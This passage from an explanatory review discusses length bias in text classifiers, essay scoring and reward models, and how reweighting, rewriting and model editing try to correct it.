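The same restriction could preserve an old length bias. In the three-parameter model, a penalty on changes would keep *b* close to −0.5. This would help if the source favoured short texts even more strongly, but it would hinder training on data that could remove the bias. Chew and colleagues assume that the pretrained model is mostly free of the shortcut, and say that their method does not cover biases from pretraining.

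## Correcting a length bias

Correcting a length bias can make a model slightly less accurate on texts like its training data, where length may be a useful clue, but more accurate on texts where the link between length and label is weaker or reversed. Whether to correct the bias therefore depends on where people will use the model.

In Baillargeon and Lamontagne's Amazon results, with 80% overlap in the training data, relying on length raised RoBERTa's score by about 2 percentage points on the matched test reviews but lowered it by about 17 on the reversed ones. By this rough estimate, relying on length improves overall results only if fewer than about one in ten future texts resemble the reversed reviews.

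### Insurance claims

The insurance files that drew Baillargeon and Lamontagne's attention to length came from a project to warn analysts early about claims that will become very expensive. The paper does not specify whether the files on these claims are longer or shorter than ordinary ones, but expensive claims probably generate more reports and correspondence.

If so, the usefulness of length depends on when the model is applied to a file. It might be trained on closed files, where a serious injury took up forty pages and a broken windscreen two. But a week after the accident, both files might be two pages long. A model that relied on length would then classify both claims as ordinary. It would miss the expensive one when a warning would be useful, since the analyst would hardly need the model once the file had grown to forty pages.

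An insurer could avoid this by training the model on each file as it stood after one week. Any remaining difference in length might be worth keeping, because an employee who writes a lot in the first week may have noticed something serious. But that difference would become misleading if the insurer changed how its staff take notes.

In their earlier study of LSTMs, Baillargeon and colleagues had stopped the models from using length by applying weight decay, which keeps a network's parameters small during training. Weight decay did not work on the insurance files.

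### Essay scores

Length bias is harder to correct in automated essay scoring because the human scores that a model learns to predict also rise with length. *Countering the Influence of Essay Length in Neural Essay Scoring* (Jeon and Strube, 2021) reports an average correlation between length and score of 0.70 in ASAP, a standard collection of essays by American school students, and 0.59 in essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers.

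Long essays may deserve higher scores because they develop an argument further, or raters may be impressed by quantity. *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* found that length affected the scores that highly trained raters gave, even after accounting for the writers' language proficiency. Length could also reflect other writing skills, so this finding does not show which explanation is right.

Jeon and Strube tested how much a simple network could gain from length. The network normally adds up its outputs for each word and divides the sum by the number of words. They instead divided by the average essay length for the assignment, so longer essays produced larger values. On ASAP, agreement with human raters, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, rose from 0.736 to 0.766, about the level of more complicated networks. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and this version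 penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The change did not help on TOEFL.

Jeon and Strube conclude that earlier networks may also have benefited from length. But most of the improvement came from one of the eight ASAP assignments, raising agreement there from 0.536 to 0.706. This was the only assignment where length correlated rather weakly with the score, so the network may have improved for another reason.

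To make the network consider content, Jeon and Strube compared each essay's word frequencies with those of low-, middle- and high-scoring essays and gave the network the three results. Agreement on ASAP rose to 0.772, or 0.786 with the pretrained model XLNet. But they appear to have added these results to the network that gave longer essays larger totals, so it could still use length. The comparison also depends on length, because a short essay lacks many of the words that a group of essays contains. Jeon and Strube did not measure whether the network relied less on length afterwards.

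Recent language models often give length less weight than human raters do. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, had 18 open-weight models score 1,000 essays from a newer version of ASAP, using only the official scoring guide. The human scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with length, compared with a median of 0.42 for the models. On a scale from 1 to 6, the median model scored the shortest fifth of the essays 0.52 points higher than the human raters did, and the longest fifth 0.78 points lower.

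*How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring* (2026) reports a similar drift in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and method it tested. But the pattern does not hold for every collection. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports that a model was moderately more sensitive to length than human raters on the ELLIPSE collection.

Rangel and Davalos then added length back in. In one example, they used 100 essays with human scores to fit the formula

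*s* = −6.91 + 0.57*m* + 1.39 ln(number of words),

where *m* is the average score from the three best open-weight models, and cut-offs turn *s* into a whole number. On average over many such fits, agreement on the remaining essays was 0.758, slightly above the 0.745 reported for pairs of human raters. Length alone reached 0.688, while the best open-weight model without correction scored 0.604 on the full set. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.748 without any correction, but it scored only 50 essays.

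Under this formula, a student could gain a point by doubling the length of an essay without improving it, provided the models did not mark the padding down. A 610-word essay that all three models scored 3 has an *s* of 3.68, which becomes a final score of 4. With the same model scores, a 305-word essay would have an *s* of about 2.72 and a final score of 3.

For this reason, Rangel and Davalos advise against using length as a scoring feature for consequential decisions, even though it improves agreement. The improvement is also less reliable on new assignments. When they fitted the formula on six assignments and tested it on the seventh, average agreement was 0.74. But on the assignment with the longest essays, agreement using length alone was only 0.49, and adding length made the scores worse than those of the best uncorrected model.

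### Matching the classes by length

A direct way to correct a length bias in a sentiment classifier is to change its training data so that length no longer predicts the label. This requires only the texts and their labels. One sorts the texts into length bins, then drops or reweights some of them until the ratio of positive to negative is the same in every bin. The table shows dropping and reweighting for 2,000 invented reviews.

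| Length | Positive reviews | Negative reviews | Kept per class when dropping | Weight of each positive review | Weight of each negative review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 words | 500 | 200 | 200 | 0.70 | 1.75 |
| 50 to 100 words | 300 | 300 | 300 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Over 100 words | 200 | 500 | 200 | 1.75 | 0.70 |

Before the correction, a classifier that knew only a review's bin could be right 65% of the time. After either correction, it could do no better than 50%. Dropping reviews leaves 1,400 of the 2,000. Reweighting keeps them all, and the training program multiplies each review's loss by

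weight = (reviews in the class × reviews in the bin) / (all reviews × reviews in that class and bin).

For short positive reviews, the weight is (1,000 × 700) / (2,000 × 500) = 0.70. Unequal weights also have a drawback, because a few heavily weighted reviews can dominate. By a standard formula for effective sample size, the 1,000 weighted positive reviews are worth about 864 equally weighted ones, compared with 700 when dropping reviews.

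These weights do not change the overall share of each class, which matters for an unbalanced dataset like Flipkart. Keeping equal numbers of each class in every length bin would balance the classes as well as the lengths. Krishna and colleagues' model trained on balanced Flipkart data labelled far too many film reviews negative, so someone who changed both the balance and the lengths could not tell which change had affected the model.

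Matching works poorly when a bin contains almost no texts from one class. If a single long positive review has to represent a hundred, the model can memorise it. Wider bins avoid this but leave differences in length within each bin. With paraphrase data, researchers must also choose whether to match the total length of a pair or the length difference within it. Jiang and colleagues matched the difference, with mixed results.

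### Removing or rewriting reviews

Baillargeon and Lamontagne tested two corrections on the Amazon and Yelp reviews they had trimmed to create a length correlation. The first removed every review whose length occurred in only one class. The second used a language model to rewrite reviews so that the lengths of the two classes overlapped more. The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy on the unmodified test sets after a single training run.

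| Training data | Length overlap | No correction | Removal | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 80% | 87.7% | 95.4% | 90.4% |
| Amazon | 50% | 70.3% | 95.2% | 77.2% |
| Amazon | 25% | 60.0% | 94.7% | 69.2% |
| Amazon | 0% | 53.2% | Impossible | 62.8% |
| Yelp | 80% | 94.4% | 98.1% | 86.6% |
| Yelp | 50% | 74.6% | 97.8% | 73.9% |
| Yelp | 25% | 64.5% | 97.5% | 79.1% |
| Yelp | 0% | 56.0% | Impossible | 69.0% |

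Removal worked about as well as training on all the original reviews, even for the Amazon version with 25% overlap, where only reviews of 70 to 85 tokens remained. But Amazon polarity is so large that this narrow range still contains many examples. Removal might leave almost nothing in a smaller dataset, such as an insurer's few dozen expensive claims.

Removal also suits these datasets unusually well, because it undoes the trimming that created the problem. In most natural data, both classes occur at nearly every length, so removal would discard almost nothing, and the data need matching by bin instead. In the invented example above, all three bins contain both classes, yet a classifier could still be right 65% of the time from length alone.

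In the rewriting method, Baillargeon and Lamontagne changed the lengths of reviews in both classes. To lengthen reviews from the short class, they inserted placeholders at random, increasing the number of tokens by 15% on average, and RoBERTa filled each placeholder with a plausible word. To shorten reviews from the long class, they replaced pairs of neighbouring words with single placeholders, which RoBERTa also filled. This can work when the classes have no lengths in common, but the changes are small, with an 80-token review growing to only about 92 tokens.

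Rewriting improved accuracy in six of the eight cases, by about 3 to 15 points. On the Yelp version with 80% overlap, however, it lowered accuracy by almost 8 points, a drop that Baillargeon and Lamontagne do not explain.

The rewriting may have created a new shortcut. Only positive reviews gained words and only negative ones lost them, so RoBERTa could have learned to recognise traces of the editing, which the test reviews do not have. Lengthening and shortening reviews from both classes would make those traces less useful for predicting the label. The inserted words may also have changed the opinion some reviews express, for example by turning "good" into "not good".

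### Why balancing one feature may not be enough

Even when a correction balances the data, a model trained on it can remain biased. Serrano, Dodge and Smith demonstrated this in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* with single words such as "nobody", which appears in 2,368 contradictions and only 13 other training pairs in the inference dataset SNLI.

One method gives each training example a weight, calculated to spread thousands of words as evenly as possible across the labels. On Quora pairs, the average deviation from an even spread fell from 15.4 to 4.7 percentage points. It fell from 5.7 to 4.0 on SNLI and from 4.2 to 1.2 on QNLI. On MultiNLI, where the words were already fairly balanced, the method increased the deviation.

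Serrano and colleagues then fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on the three datasets that had improved. They tested it on examples containing words strongly linked to a label, and compared its accuracy on examples with the word's usual label and examples with a different one. On SNLI and Quora, the models were still significantly more accurate on the usual labels, although the evidence of bias was weaker than before. On QNLI, they found no significant bias after reweighting. LSTMs without pretraining remained biased on all three datasets, so pretraining cannot be the only cause of the bias.

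One possible reason is that weights do not add variety. A model still trains on only 13 unusual pairs with "nobody", however heavily they are weighted. Another is that the weights strengthened links between labels and pairs of neighbouring words. For 200 randomly chosen word pairs, the average deviation rose from 5.9 to 12.2 points on SNLI, from 13.4 to 17.3 on QNLI and from 21.5 to 22.4 on Quora. A model could learn the old associations through these word pairs.

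Part of the increase may be noise, because many word pairs are rare and a single heavily weighted example can dominate their results. The increase on Quora was also small, yet the models trained on Quora stayed biased. Word pairs therefore probably don't fully explain the bias.

For length, the equivalent of these word pairs would be features that tend to come with long texts, such as full stops, paragraph breaks and connectives like "however" and "then". If they depended only on length, matching the lengths would balance them too. But suppose that, among 150-word reviews, complaints have more sentences than praise because they recount events one by one. After matching, having many full stops would still point to a negative review. Long reviews of any kind have many full stops, so a model that learned this cue would again favour "negative" for long reviews, even though length and label were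 uncorrelated in its training data.

Reweighting could also create new associations between other features and the labels. Long positive reviews receive large weights, and if many of them are about novels, words like "chapter" and "author" will become more strongly associated with praise. Comparing punctuation, connectives and product types between the classes before and after reweighting would reveal such changes. Serrano and colleagues worked with short texts and did not test length, so the size of these effects is unknown.

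### Editing the model

Someone who cannot retrain a model can try to offset its bias with examples in the prompt, as Schoch and Ji did, or to disable the parts of the model that carry the shortcut. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) did the latter in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, where the shortcut was actors' names in film reviews.

They fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on excerpts from IMDB reviews. They inserted one actor's name only into positive training reviews and another's only into negative ones. With these names in 0.3% of the training reviews, accuracy fell by an average of 33 percentage points when a test review contained the name associated with the opposite label.

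To find the cause, Eshuijs and colleagues ran the model on a review containing one of these names. They then replaced each component's output, one at a time, with what it produced when the same review had a neutral name. The largest changes came from a few attention heads in the late layers. Attention heads move information between words, and these ones focused on the name and pushed the model towards a label.

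Switching off the heads with the strongest influence on the label reduced the names' average effect from 30 points to 6, while accuracy on reviews with the original names changed by less than one point. The effect of the name associated with negative reviews fell from about 20 points to 1, but the other name's effect fell only from 41 to 11. Eshuijs and colleagues warn that later heads can compensate for disabled ones.

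Length may be harder to remove this way because it is a property of the whole text, whereas an actor's name occupies a few tokens that an attention head can single out.

Fein and colleagues edited length more directly in their five reward models. They compared each model's internal activity for concise and wordy versions of the same correct answers to mathematics problems. The difference between the two averages gives a direction *p*, scaled to length 1. They then removed the part of each activation *h* that lay along it:

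edited *h* = *h* − (*p* · *h*)*p*.

This narrowed the gap between the models' accuracy on concise and wordy answers. On RewardBench2, it lowered average accuracy only from 70.1% to 69.3%, and it reduced the rank correlation between an answer's length and its score in the older DeBERTa model from 0.61 to 0.07. But Fein and colleagues calculated a new direction for open-ended questions instead of reusing the one from mathematics, so a direction found on one review dataset may not suit another.

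A cruder edit can make a model much less accurate. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove a preference for Markdown formatting (such as headings and bold text) from six reward models. Subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain answers lowered overall accuracy from about 70% to between 48% and 60%, close to guessing. They instead used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activity into many narrower features, and switched off the ten features most closely tied to formatting. Accuracy rose by 7.3 points where formatting favoured the wrong answer and fell by 5.1 points where it favoured the right one.

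### Length corrections in reward models

Length bias has persisted in reward models despite many attempts to correct it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) retested a published method that estimates how a reward model's scores vary with length and subtracts the trend. Across all the answers to one set of questions, the average strength of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But a reward model has to choose between answers to the same question, and when the researchers compared only those, all four newer models tended to give shorter answers higher scores after the correction. In three of them, the correlation was stronger than before. A sentiment classifier could have a similar problem if a correction removed its average length bias but left opposite biases for reviews of novels and reviews of phone chargers.

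Lamparth and colleagues also trained an instruction-tuned model, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, with a reward that penalised each token. At the highest penalty, answers averaged 170 tokens, compared with 204 without a penalty. But the model also became more confident, and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Neither change occurred when they trained it without the penalty. They suggest that penalising length discourages cautious wording, which reward models already tend to score poorly. They also surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in this kind of training, and found none that had measured enough other features of the resulting answers to rule out such a side effect.
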